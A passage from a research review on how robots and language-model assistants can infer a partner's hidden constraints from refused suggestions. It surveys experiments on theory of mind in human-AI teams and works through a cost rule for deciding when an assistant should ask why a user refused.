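Ye and colleagues' helper failed only one more time than the helper given the true limit in each of the rod and fixed-arm tasks, and two more times in the mobile task, so better inference could have prevented few of the remaining failures. Even the helper given the true limit failed 8 out of 27 times in the mobile task, perhaps partly because the planner compared only four sequences at a time, against 64 in the rod task.

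In the fixed-arm task, the helper that learned nothing is a poor baseline for judging how much the inference helped. It never succeeded, even without obstacles, while CE-CM-Div succeeded in 44% of the obstacle tasks with estimates no more accurate than guessing "no restrictions". The uninformed helper probably failed because it planned with the prior over all the candidate limits, most of which the partner didn't have.

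The conditions also favoured Ye and colleagues' method. The simulated robots chose their actions according to the model the method assumes, and the demonstrations covered a range of movements so that different limits would affect them.

### If the partner were a person

Ye and colleagues say that they deliberately assumed known goals, a finite list of limits and a known model of how the partner chooses. They also treat the partner's limits as fixed. All four assumptions would be hard to keep with people.

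An untried action is informative only if it would have served the partner's goal. If a worker takes the long way round to talk to a friend, a robot that thinks she is only delivering a box may wrongly infer that the short way is closed to her. A person's limits are also harder to list than a robot arm's, so they are more likely to be misspecified. For example, her shoulder may hurt only when she reaches behind her. Her limits may also have changed by the time the robot helps her.

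The model of how a partner chooses actions is probably the hardest to get right. In the closest test with people, *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* used 225 recordings of 15 participants playing a cooking game with an AI assistant. The rules barred participants from certain actions, such as handling vegetables. A method assuming that people follow the single best plan for their abilities got 46% to 75% of their ten capabilities wrong, depending on the restriction. CE-CM-Div, which allowed for up to 50 different plans, reduced this to 27% to 39%.

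Allowing for varied behaviour clearly helped, but the estimates were still poor. Under two of the three sets of restrictions, participants lacked three of the ten capabilities. A robot that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the capabilities, compared with 29% and 27% for CE-CM-Div. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so they did not test whether the estimates would have helped people cook.

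The cooking game is difficult for this kind of inference because many plans are about equally good. A player who can chop tomatoes loses little by leaving them to the assistant. In a simulated tidying task, where some plans were clearly better than others, the original single-plan method learned the partner's capabilities almost perfectly after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% for one type of partner and below 5% for another. With simulated partners in the cooking game, the method still learned not to assign many of the jobs the partner couldn't do, but corrections hardly fell for two of the three types. Knowing what the partner could do was not enough to predict which of several good plans it would choose.

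When watching reveals so little, asking may be better. In the storeroom example, if the partner refuses once to move the heavy box, the odds that she is unable to move it, versus facing no obstacle, rise by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If her colleague usually moves the heavy boxes, the robot would have to watch her leave about 44 of them alone to learn as much.

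## Language-model assistants and rejected suggestions

Asking is easier for a language-model assistant than for most robots, because it already communicates in sentences. Users often refuse in sentences too, and may give a full reason, part of one, or only a hint.

Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, analysed 55 conversations from a radio programme about personal finance and found 12 rejected proposals. Three of them show different grounds for turning down a plan:

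- A precondition fails. The host said there was no reason for a caller not to have a retirement account for the previous year. The caller replied that he thought such accounts had only started this year.
- The plan is unattractive. The host recommended treasury notes, and a caller answered that they didn't seem wise for someone in her tax bracket.
- The plan conflicts with another intention. The host suggested cashing in some life insurance policies, and a caller said that she had been considering borrowing the money.

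None of these callers said "no", so the host had to infer that they were objecting. In the insurance example, he also had to assume that the caller still intended to borrow.

A failed precondition is a hard constraint, and finding a plan unattractive is a preference. A conflicting intention is neither, because the caller might have been happy to cash in the policies if she hadn't already had another plan. The host offered to "play it both ways", which would not have helped someone who wasn't allowed to cash them in.

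A stated reason can also be mistaken. The host told the first caller that retirement accounts had in fact been available the year before to anyone without a company pension. The caller then mentioned that his employer had a pension, so he hadn't been eligible. An assistant that accepted his first explanation would have been right about him but given the wrong advice to the next person who asked.

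Walker also found that callers who repeated the host's words with a rising tone were questioning the proposal, while those who used a level or falling tone were accepting it. A typed reply loses this information unless the user adds a question mark. Walker set aside plain refusals such as "I don't want to" because they are easy to recognise, but they are the hardest to interpret for an assistant that needs to know the reason.

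### Rejections without a reason

No benchmark appears to isolate how well language models infer a person's constraints from unexplained rejections. Several recent benchmarks test parts of the problem, all with simulated users.

The task is much easier when users explain what they want instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built 10,000 artificial conversations about restaurants, hotels and attractions, in which the traveller sometimes rejects a suggestion and refines the request. After a rejection, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special training for the task, made a correct recommendation 98.8% of the time. However, it chose from only eight places, and the same model had written the conversations.

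In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulated user rejects a recommendation if it breaks an explicit condition, such as a time or price limit, and otherwise accepts it. The user gives no reason for a rejection, but an agent can take each one as a sign that a condition was broken, as in yes-or-no constraint learning. Real users also reject recommendations because they dislike them. The agent must recall the user's preferences from earlier interactions too, so its overall score would not show how much it had learned from rejections.

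VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), tests whether a model asks useful questions. The simulated user reveals a hidden need only when a question touches on it, and otherwise gives a deliberately uninformative answer such as "I haven't decided yet".

An assistant also has to act on the rejections it has received. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) reports that language models searching a catalogue for improvements can propose a rejected candidate again even though the rejection is visible to them.

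*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) reports the nearest test of what a reason adds to a rejection. In one task, a simulated user wants films that meet several hidden requirements, such as a genre and a decade. The method guesses one requirement at a time, recommends films that satisfy it, and adopts the guess only if several responses in a row don't contradict it. If each response has a 30% chance of contradicting a false guess, for example, the chance that none of five responses contradicts it is about 17%.

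Li and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on film recommendations: the user's ordinary sentences, a signal that showed only whether those sentences contradicted the current guess, and a signal that could also identify a requirement the films did not meet. The table shows how often each method ended with a successful recommendation. The three prompting methods used Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

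| Method | Ordinary sentences | Contradiction signal only | Signal and named requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| Reflexion, which keeps notes on its failures | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Self-Refine, which revises its own answers | 21% | 26% | 32% |
| Li and colleagues' method | not tested | 51% | 90% |

Every method did better when the feedback named the requirement. The prompting methods did worst with ordinary sentences, even though the other two kinds of feedback came from those same sentences, so much of their difficulty was in working out what the user meant. The last row is not quite a fair comparison, because the prompting methods could make only 20 attempts and Li and colleagues' method had a different limit. When every method had 20 attempts and named requirements, Li and colleagues' method succeeded 73% of the time and the best prompting method 42%.

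The contradiction signal is also more informative than a plain "no". Suppose the assistant has guessed that the user wants a film from the 1980s, and she rejects its suggestion because she wants a comedy. The signal shows no contradiction, so the assistant learns that the decade isn't the problem. From a plain "no", it would learn only that something was wrong. Unexplained refusals would therefore probably produce lower scores than the scores in the middle column.

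Named requirements matter more when many explanations are possible. In a code-breaking game with three hidden requirements, Li and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 9 to 60. The average number of guesses their method had to test rose from 9 to 51 with the contradiction signal alone, but only from 4 to 18 with named requirements.

Testing a reason before adopting it also protects against false reasons. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the named requirements with wrong ones, their method succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted each requirement immediately. This is encouraging for assistants whose users give excuses instead of their real reasons. But the wrong requirements in this test were random and the contradiction signal stayed reliable, whereas a tactful user might keep to the same excuse and reject anything that contradicts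 it.

Contradictions may be difficult to detect in real conversation. Li and colleagues used fixed rules, which suit a simulated user with predictable phrasing. When they used a language model to detect them instead, the version without named requirements found at least one successful recommendation in only 21% of runs, down from 57%.

### Knowing a constraint and planning around it

An assistant can identify a constraint correctly and still propose something that breaks it. Li and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to 50 travel-planning requests. With Qwen3-4B writing the plans, the method identified all of the user's requirements 84% of the time, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it identified all the requirements 86% of the time, and 90% of the plans passed.

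Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, test separately whether a model can infer people's beliefs and whether it can act on them. In their task, five people must schedule five meetings across 16 time slots. Some of their existing commitments can be moved for a penalty, and others are fixed. Two people then discover that a commitment they thought they could move is fixed, and they tell either the whole group or only one intermediary. The model reads the entire story. In one test, it must state what each person believes about everybody's calendar. In the other, it must find the workable schedule with the lowest penalty, given what each person knows.

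On 455 matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got every set of beliefs right but found the best schedule in only 309. Qwen3.5-9B found the best schedule in 227 cases but got the beliefs right in only 66. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the best schedule in every case, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in about 81%.

In a smaller set of 335 cases, 65 of Claude's schedules broke a constraint the person knew about, a more serious failure than the 38 that would have worked but cost more than necessary. Giving Claude the correct beliefs in symbolic form raised the number of best schedules from 232 to 283 but still left 52 cases without one, so planning accounted for much of the difficulty. An assistant could pass the constraints it has inferred to an ordinary scheduling program, the kind Yin and colleagues used to calculate the best schedules.

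The schedules are a weak test of whether a model can take another person's perspective. Yin and colleagues found that in 96% of cases, the best schedule given all the facts was also the best one given what each person knew. A model could therefore score well while ignoring who knew what. The people in the stories also state their constraints in messages, so the model never has to infer one from a refusal.

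*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has language models act as partners in a simulated house. Each partner is barred from some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, and they succeeded in about 5% of attempts on average. Yet they averaged 45% on questions about what their partners knew.

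Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report a partner's knowledge but can't reliably use it. Their results on the standard tasks complicate that conclusion, because Gemini-Pro completed 39% of attempts but scored only 28% on the questions, and Gemini-Flash showed a similar pattern. The software that created the harder tasks mostly used examples that leading models had failed, which would tend to lower the completion rate more than the question scores. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

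One failure in EnactToM resembles the problem of interpreting a refusal. A model repeatedly asked its partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter, wasting two messages before it changed the plan. The partner couldn't have told from this whether the model had failed to understand the constraint or had understood it and not used it. A user who gets a second unsuitable suggestion from an assistant can't tell either. Explaining the constraint again would help only if the assistant hadn't understood it.

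### What travellers don't say

Real users' reasons can be harder to guess than a simulated user's. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. The travellers also planned trips with Gemini and Tripadvisor while thinking aloud, so the researchers could hear why travellers objected to suggestions. The last column of the table gives a wrong conclusion an assistant might have drawn without hearing the reason.

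| Suggestion | The traveller's objection | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Places chosen to match an interest in "nature" | He didn't count beaches as nature | He doesn't like being outdoors |
| Four museum visits in three days | He had expressed only a general interest in museums | He dislikes museums |
| Biking trails, after a request for "short trails" | She had meant a different kind of trail | She wants longer trails |
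| A restaurant from a list filtered for families | A review called it extremely noisy, which would scare her child | She dislikes the food |

The objection to the museums is about the trip as a whole, since any one museum might have been fine. The objections to the beaches and the biking trails come from misunderstandings. A person's history can also be ambiguous. Two travellers were returning to cities they knew, but one wanted to revisit familiar places and the other wanted to avoid them.

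Travellers couldn't always say what they wanted. One traveller knew what kind of hotel she liked but found it too abstract to explain to the system, so she preferred to look through the options herself. Travel agents dealt with this by asking about concrete experiences. One asked clients about their most memorable trips, and when they described a meal in Paris, she concluded that food was important to them. Another asked clients who liked hiking whether they meant easy paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains. The AI tools rarely questioned vague or unrealistic requests.

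Sun and colleagues identify 11 things that people do with constraints and preferences while planning, and suggest how an AI system could take part in each. For inferring unstated needs, they propose that the system suggest a hidden constraint and the user confirm or correct it. After a traveller rejects a third hotel far from a station, for example, the assistant might ask whether she needs to be within walking distance of one. She can say yes or explain that she doesn't mind the distance but has heavy luggage.

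This seems a sensible compromise between asking an open question and guessing silently, but Sun and colleagues haven't tested it. They also observed AI tools from the summer of 2024, so their criticisms may not apply to current tools.

### When to ask

Every question takes up some of the user's time. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, consider a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. If it asks for confirmation too often, it stops being useful, but if it acts too independently, it may do something the user didn't expect. They say an agent should weigh the disruption of asking against the value of what it might learn.

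A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess about the reason is right, and L the cost of acting on a wrong one. Let C be the cost to the user of answering a question, including any discomfort, and a the probability that the assistant has the right reason after hearing the answer. Then

expected cost of guessing = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of asking = C + (1 − a) × L

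and the assistant should ask when

p < a − C / L

Suppose a user has rejected a suggestion and the assistant is 60% sure that the price was too high. If it asks, it has a 95% chance of learning the true reason. The table measures the burden on the user in minutes of their time, with discomfort converted into minutes. All the figures are invented.

| Next step | Cost of a wrong guess (L) | Cost of answering (C) | Expected cost of guessing | Expected cost of asking | Ask if p is below |
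|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest another restaurant | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 45% |
| Book a non-refundable hotel room | 60 | 1 | 24 | 4 | 93% |
| Book the same room when the reason is private | 60 | 25 | 24 | 28 | 53% |

When a user rejects a restaurant, the assistant should suggest another, because the user can quickly reject that one too. When a user rejects a hotel, the assistant should ask why before it books a room elsewhere. If the question is likely to expose something private, asking is slightly worse than guessing, but neither is a good choice.

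The assistant would do better to ask what the room needs to have, because a user with a bad knee can then ask for the ground floor without mentioning her knee. If this question takes 2 minutes and gives the assistant an 85% chance of choosing a suitable room, the expected time lost is 2 + 0.15 × 60, or 11 minutes. The assistant could also look for a cheap room on the ground floor. A room like that would suit her whether the problem was the price or the stairs, so the assistant wouldn't need to know which it was.

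The assistant can also use the rule to decide when to suggest a reason for the user to confirm. In the restaurant example, suppose that saying "yes" to "Would you like somewhere cheaper?" takes a quarter of a minute, while correcting a wrong suggestion takes a minute. If the assistant is 60% sure of the reason, the average time to answer is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.55 minutes. Adding 0.1 for the remaining risk of error gives 0.65, which is less than the 0.8 for guessing.

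However, people may agree with a wrong suggestion because it is close enough, or because it saves them from giving the real reason. If this lowers a from 95% to 85%, the expected cost rises to 0.85 and guessing is better again. For the hotel booking, the confirming question would then have an expected cost of about 9.6, compared with 4 for the open question. An assistant should therefore be more careful about suggesting the answer when a mistake would be serious.

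Asking the user why she dislikes a hotel is of little use if she doesn't know or answers "whatever", because a is then no higher than p and the assistant has wasted her time. It could instead show her two contrasting hotels, since travellers in Sun and colleagues' study often discovered what they wanted by looking at examples.

The answers to other questions can also help with later choices. If the user wants help choosing ten restaurants, and each wrong guess would waste 2 minutes, L becomes 20 and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. This assumes that her reason for rejecting a suggestion will still apply next time. Mirsky and colleagues warn that assistants need to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. A user who rejects an expensive restaurant the week before payday may be happy to go there the week after.

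The rule also depends on p being accurate. An assistant that assigns 95% confidence to guesses that are right only 60% of the time would book the hotel room without asking. Developers could check for this by comparing an assistant's stated confidence with how often users later confirm its guesses, though users who confirm wrong guesses out of politeness would make it look more accurate than it is.

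Silent inference can also uncover private reasons. An assistant that reads its user's email might work out that she keeps rejecting Thursday meetings because she has medical treatment that day. Asking her to confirm this would reveal the inference, and might embarrass her if a colleague could see the screen. The assistant can instead stop proposing Thursdays and, if a colleague suggests one, reply that she isn't available, without mentioning the treatment to anyone. Current assistants may not always be so discreet. In EnactToM, some models announced their own private goals so early that their partners could block them.

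## Experiments on whether modelling the partner improves teamwork

Working out why someone refused is useful only if the team then gets more done or people find the work more pleasant. An agent with a model of its partner may do well because of other strengths, so its success alone doesn't show that the model helped. For example, the frozen-lake robot that estimated compliance also planned further ahead than the robot it beat.

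### What a fair test needs

The simplest experiment compares two versions of the same agent, one that infers its partner's constraints from refused actions and one that doesn't. Everything else should be the same, including the planner, the speed and the information about the task.

The partners should be real people, because simulated ones often behave exactly as the agent's model assumes. There should also be more of them than the five people in the clean-up pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two separate groups, an experiment needs about 140 people in each group.

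Researchers should randomly assign people to the version with the inference or the one without it, or have everyone work with both, because some people benefit more from an AI partner than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates people's theory of mind in human-AI collaboration. People with more of it performed better with the AI but not alone, and the estimated benefit of having the AI was close to zero for people with none. If more of the people with strong theory of mind happened to get the version with the inference, that version would look more effective than it was.

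The task must also require the inference. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises a series of studies in ASIST, a US defence research programme, because the AI helpers were meant to use theory of mind but teams could do the tasks without it, perhaps even optimally. A storeroom experiment would have the same flaw if the hoist were free and always available, because the robot could offer it to everybody. A test of inference from refusals needs participants who can refuse and who have different hidden reasons that call for different responses.

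A third version of the agent, which knows the person's true constraints, is useful for interpreting the result. Researchers can assign the constraints themselves, as Lee and colleagues did in the shopping task, or measure them. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), researchers assessed how well participants could do cookie-decorating tasks before the experiment and used the results to design a suitable computer teammate. They could have given an agent the same measurements. The three scores then show how much of the possible gain the inference achieved:

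share of possible gain = (with inference − without) / (told the truth − without)

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses a similar scale, where 0 is a team that doesn't act on beliefs about its members and 1 is the same coordinator with true beliefs. In the invented examples below, the agent without the inference always scores 100.

| With inference | Told the truth | Share of possible gain | Interpretation |
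|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 112 | 83% | Better inference could add little |
| 110 | 150 | 20% | The agent is missing most of the benefit |
| 101 | 102 | 50% | Knowing the constraints hardly helps this agent |

In the last case, the task may not depend on the constraints, or the agent may be bad at planning around them, as some language models were in Yin and colleagues' scheduling task.

Finally, researchers should measure what the team produces separately from what people think of the agent, because the two can give different answers.

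### Switching a theory-of-mind module on and off

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the same agent with and without a theory-of-mind module in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game often used in teamwork research. A person and an AI each control a cook in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles, where they can easily block each other. The pair must make three kinds of burger, which share ingredients, before the orders expire. If nobody takes the beef off the heat in time, the pan catches fire. A correct burger earns 15 to 25 points, while a wrong burger or a missed order loses 10.

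The agent runs on GPT-4o mini, a language model that is too slow to choose every move, so fixed rules handle routine cooking. The model adjusts the agent's priorities every 25 time steps of a 500-step game. Every 75 steps, the theory-of-mind module uses the game history to write a short description of the person's habits, such as which orders they take first, and to suggest how the agent should adapt. The other modules use this text to choose actions and messages.

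When Zhang and colleagues switched the module off, the agent lost the explicit description of its partner. But both versions still reviewed the game history in another step, where they were also prompted to consider how to coordinate better with the human player. The experiment therefore tested how much the description helped an agent that could already adapt to some extent.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people and analysed data from 68, excluding those who played passively or had incomplete data. Each person played three games with each version. They knew that the two colours marked different kinds of agent, but not how the kinds differed. The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. The table gives each person's best score with each version, averaged across participants.

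| Who could send messages | People | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score. Across all 68 people, the average was 171.5 with it off and 171.3 with it on. Standard deviations ranged from 18 to 35 points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points but would probably have detected a 20-point one.

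With a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this improvement as significant, but an ordinary t-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the improvement was real, it may have disappeared with human partners because people adapt too. A person who sees that the agent is cooking beef can start on the lettuce, whether or not the agent has modelled their habits.

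Communication did affect the score, which was highest when nobody could send messages and lowest when both partners could. Teams with two-way messages also averaged 0.77 more failures, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and participants said that sending them interfered with playing. They also found it hard to pay attention to the agent's messages, and some noticed that these didn't match its actions. An agent should probably wait until the person has finished any urgent task before asking why they ignored its suggestion.

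### Feeling understood

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" when the module was on (p < 0.001). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen rating from a game with the module would be higher than one from a game without it about 59% of the time. Participants also felt they understood the agent better, but this difference was about half as large.

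Most participants judged whether the agent understood them by how well it coordinated with them, for example whether it avoided repeating work they were already doing. The agent's share of the work rose by only 2 percentage points when the module was on. An agent that makes people feel understood may be worth having even if the team scores no higher, since people may be more willing to keep working with it. But their ratings are poor evidence that it has understood them correctly.

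This study tested partner modelling in general and came closest to refusals in one line of the module's prompt, which included a question about whether the person followed the agent's suggestions, ignored them or gave feedback. In one example, the module's output stated that the player might not always follow suggestions and that the agent should therefore communicate more clearly. The player might equally have been busy or had a better plan. Zhang and colleagues gave participants no hidden limits and did not test whether the agent could tell why participants ignored its suggestions.

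Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, found a similar division between practical tasks and personal conversations. They tested four ways of improving theory of mind in language models, two that changed the prompt and two that trained the model further. All four improved performance on standard tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about the characters' minds.

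Gong and colleagues then simulated conversations with users about mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming and editing, and none of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement. On the question-answering tasks, GPT-4o scored 83.2% without the techniques and at most 83.4% with them, while one version of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B became significantly worse at physics. In simulated counselling conversations, several techniques produced significant improvements, but the largest gain in the overall score was 0.21 points, and the best scores were around 7.5.

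In a further experiment, 100 people discussed personal problems, such as academic pressure, and ranked replies from different versions of a model. The improvements were often too subtle for them to notice. Gong and colleagues used models that are now old, and did not test how those models interpreted refusals.

### Making the AI's intentions clear

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (a different team from the one that built MICoBot) found in experiments that a better model of the partner did improve performance. Their agent models what the person thinks it is trying to do, and it can influence that belief by how it moves.

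In their example, a person and a robot need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and the hydrant is closer to the person. A robot that expects the person to take the closest tool will go the long way round to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the robot can head for the hydrant, and the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher instead.

The main experiments used a similar problem on an 8 × 8 grid. The person and the AI could each reach one star and one triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same shape without colliding. They couldn't talk, but they could see each other move.

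Yu and colleagues assume that the person uses Bayes' rule to update their belief about the AI's goal, based on how likely an ordinary person pursuing each goal would be to make the AI's moves. To estimate these probabilities, they recorded 190 people playing the game. The resulting model predicted 79% of moves in a separate test group, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people always took the shortest path.

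In the second experiment, 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed where each player was going. When the AI had not been trained to make its goal clear, they were right only 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. They did much better when Yu and colleagues trained the AI to move in ways that would make its goal obvious to a person who reasoned according to the researchers' model.

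In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned each of 400 people to play 30 games with one of five agents. The researchers trained two of the agents in the same way but with different simulated partners, which makes them a particularly fair comparison. Behavior-AI's partner moved like a person but ignored the AI's intentions, while Belief-AI's partner also tried to infer the AI's goal. With real people, Belief-AI performed significantly better than Behavior-AI (p < 0.0001) and also outperformed the other three agents. It also outperformed Behavior-AI in a second experiment with 300 people on smaller grids.

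In one layout, for example, Belief-AI moved upwards to signal that it was going to the star, and 10 of its 12 partners went there too. An agent trained with copies of itself moved downwards, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same shape. In another layout, the two agents did about equally well because most agents waited for the person to show a preference and then followed.

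Belief-AI's advantage depends on its partner trying to infer its goal. In simulations with such a partner, Belief-AI scored 0.77 and Behavior-AI scored 0.66. With a partner that ignored the AI's intentions, Belief-AI scored 0.58 and Behavior-AI scored 0.63. The results with real people therefore suggest that enough of them paid attention to the AI's intentions to make it worth assuming that they would.

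Yu and colleagues' participants were free to choose either goal and had no hidden constraints, so the experiments did not test inference from refusals. The agent also used the same model for everybody instead of learning about each partner. But the method might prevent some refusals. If a robot makes it clear which box it means, a worker is less likely to mistake the box for a heavier one and refuse.

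### The partner people choose

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, examined whether the AI partner that scores most is also the one people prefer. A person and an AI tried to intercept moving targets, each worth up to 15 points, before they left a circular arena. The person clicked on a target to pursue it. The arena held at most 5 targets at once in one condition and at most 15 in the other.

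The researchers designed five agents with the same basic planner. Each participant played with two of them in each condition and chose a favourite. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the one they compared it with, based on 287 participants.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the best targets regardless of the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
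| Omit | Leaves the targets the person is about to collect | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but prefers low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, the Ignorant agent's teams had the highest average score, closely followed by the Omit agent's. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself in both conditions, while its human partners did worst. It often intercepted targets they were already pursuing.

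The gap between a person's score and the AI's score predicted people's choices better than the scores themselves did. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they disliked falling behind the AI more than being ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also disliked agents that took their targets.

Comparing the Ignorant and Omit agents is close to comparing an agent that knows nothing about its partner's intentions with one that is told what they are. The Omit agent receives the person's target directly from the game, but its teams scored about the same as the Ignorant agent's. When there were few targets and people had to choose between the two agents, 82% chose the Omit agent. An agent that had to guess the person's target and then used the guess in the same way would probably not score higher than the Omit agent, but it might still be much more popular than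 the Ignorant one.

Participants in Mayer and colleagues' study could not refuse anything the AI did. The study tested consideration for a partner's current plan, which is more general than inferring why someone rejected a proposal. In the storeroom, however, a worker may turn down a robot's help out of the same wish to contribute, because she doesn't want it to do most of the work.

### Gains from a better grasp of the task

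An agent may also seem to need theory of mind only because it uses other information poorly. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, using recordings of MindCraft, a task in which two people make a particular material in the building game Minecraft. Each player has only part of the recipe and can work with only some of the blocks, so they have to chat to share information. A program uses the recordings to predict which steps are missing from each player's recipe.

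The players also answered questions during the game, such as what their partner was making. In 2023, Bara and colleagues reported that a program predicted missing steps better if it first learned to predict some of these answers. Bortoletto and colleagues built a new program that represented the recipe as a network of materials and ruled out links that would break the structure of MindCraft recipes.

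The table shows how well each program predicted the steps missing from a player's own recipe. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of predicted steps that are correct with the share of missing steps that the program finds. The last column gives the best result from any combination of the learned theory-of-mind information.

| Program | Without theory of mind | Best with theory of mind |
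|---|---|---|
| Bara and colleagues' program | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| New program, impossible links allowed | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| New program, impossible links ruled out | 57.6 | 58.5 |

Ruling out impossible links more than doubled the new program's score when it ran without theory of mind. It also reduced the largest gain from adding theory of mind, which fell from 4.0 points to 0.9. Theory of mind produced no statistically significant gain in either Bara and colleagues' program or the full version of the new one.

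Bortoletto and colleagues also gave the programs the players' actual answers, which is a version of the told-the-truth comparison. The new program's score rose from 58.2 to at most 58.6, so more accurate predictions of these answers would hardly have helped. The one exception was the older program's score for predicting the *partner's* missing steps, which rose from 60.9 to 66.0 with the true answers. The older program was also better than the new one at this second task, so the new method was not better in every respect.

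The study used recorded conversations, so it can't show whether a live team would have worked faster, and it did not examine refusals. The answers covered only a few narrow questions about the partner's knowledge and activities. Knowing that a partner can't lift heavy boxes might be more useful than knowing which block they are making. But researchers should check whether a better understanding of the task would produce the same improvement before crediting it to theory of mind. For instance, if every box over 40 kilograms needs a hoist, a robot that knows this rule doesn't have to infer anything from a worker's refusal to lift one.

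Comparisons between whole systems also don't show whether modelling the partner is what improves teamwork. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent that plays a modified version of Overcooked. The agent first learns several types of strategy from simulated games. During a new game, it predicts the partner's next action under each type and gives more weight to the types that predict well. It can change its estimate if the partner starts to play differently. It performed better with people than existing agents did, but those agents also differed from it in how they had learned to play. Its types describe what a partner does but not why, so someone who can't chop vegetables could be assigned the same type as someone who chooses not to.

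### Interpreting a partner's reasons

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours or numbers from a limited supply, so a player has to work out why a teammate chose a particular hint. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play the game, each in a team of five copies of itself.

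Whenever a player gave a hint, the program recorded the player's stated reason for it, the recipient's interpretation, and the player's prediction of that interpretation. Another language model then judged how well these statements agreed. The recipient showed first-order theory of mind if it understood the player's reason, and the player showed second-order theory of mind if it correctly predicted the recipient's interpretation.

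Models with higher first-order scores generally did better in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation for second-order scores was 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for collaboration than higher-order reasoning. This is plausible, but a standard test for comparing two related correlations gives a p-value of about 0.11 on their reported scores for the 14 models. More capable models may be better at both playing Hanabi and interpreting hints without one skill causing the other. Llama-3.3-70B had a first-order score of 82 but scored only 7 in the game, while Qwen3-30B had a first-order score of 73 and scored 20.

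These results are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that an AI can benefit from modelling what people think it intends. Yu and colleagues changed the agent's model of its partner and measured the effect, while Liang and colleagues compared different language models. The tasks also differ, since an unclear movement on the grid can send a person to the wrong goal before the AI can correct it.

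Liang and colleagues' Hanabi study involved no people and no refusals. Interpreting a hint is similar to interpreting a refusal, because the agent has to infer a reason from a very short message. But a Hanabi player chooses a hint in order to be understood, whereas a worker who refuses a task because of a bad back may prefer to keep her reason private.

### Why an accurate model can still hurt

Even if an agent usually infers its partner's reasons correctly, acting on them can do more harm than good. Beaumaster and Schrater describe the average benefit of acting on a belief as

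benefit = a + (1 − a) × ℓ

where *a* is the probability that the belief is right and ℓ is the value of acting on a wrong one. Acting on a correct belief is worth 1, and not acting is worth 0. If ℓ is negative, acting is worthwhile only when

a > |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|)

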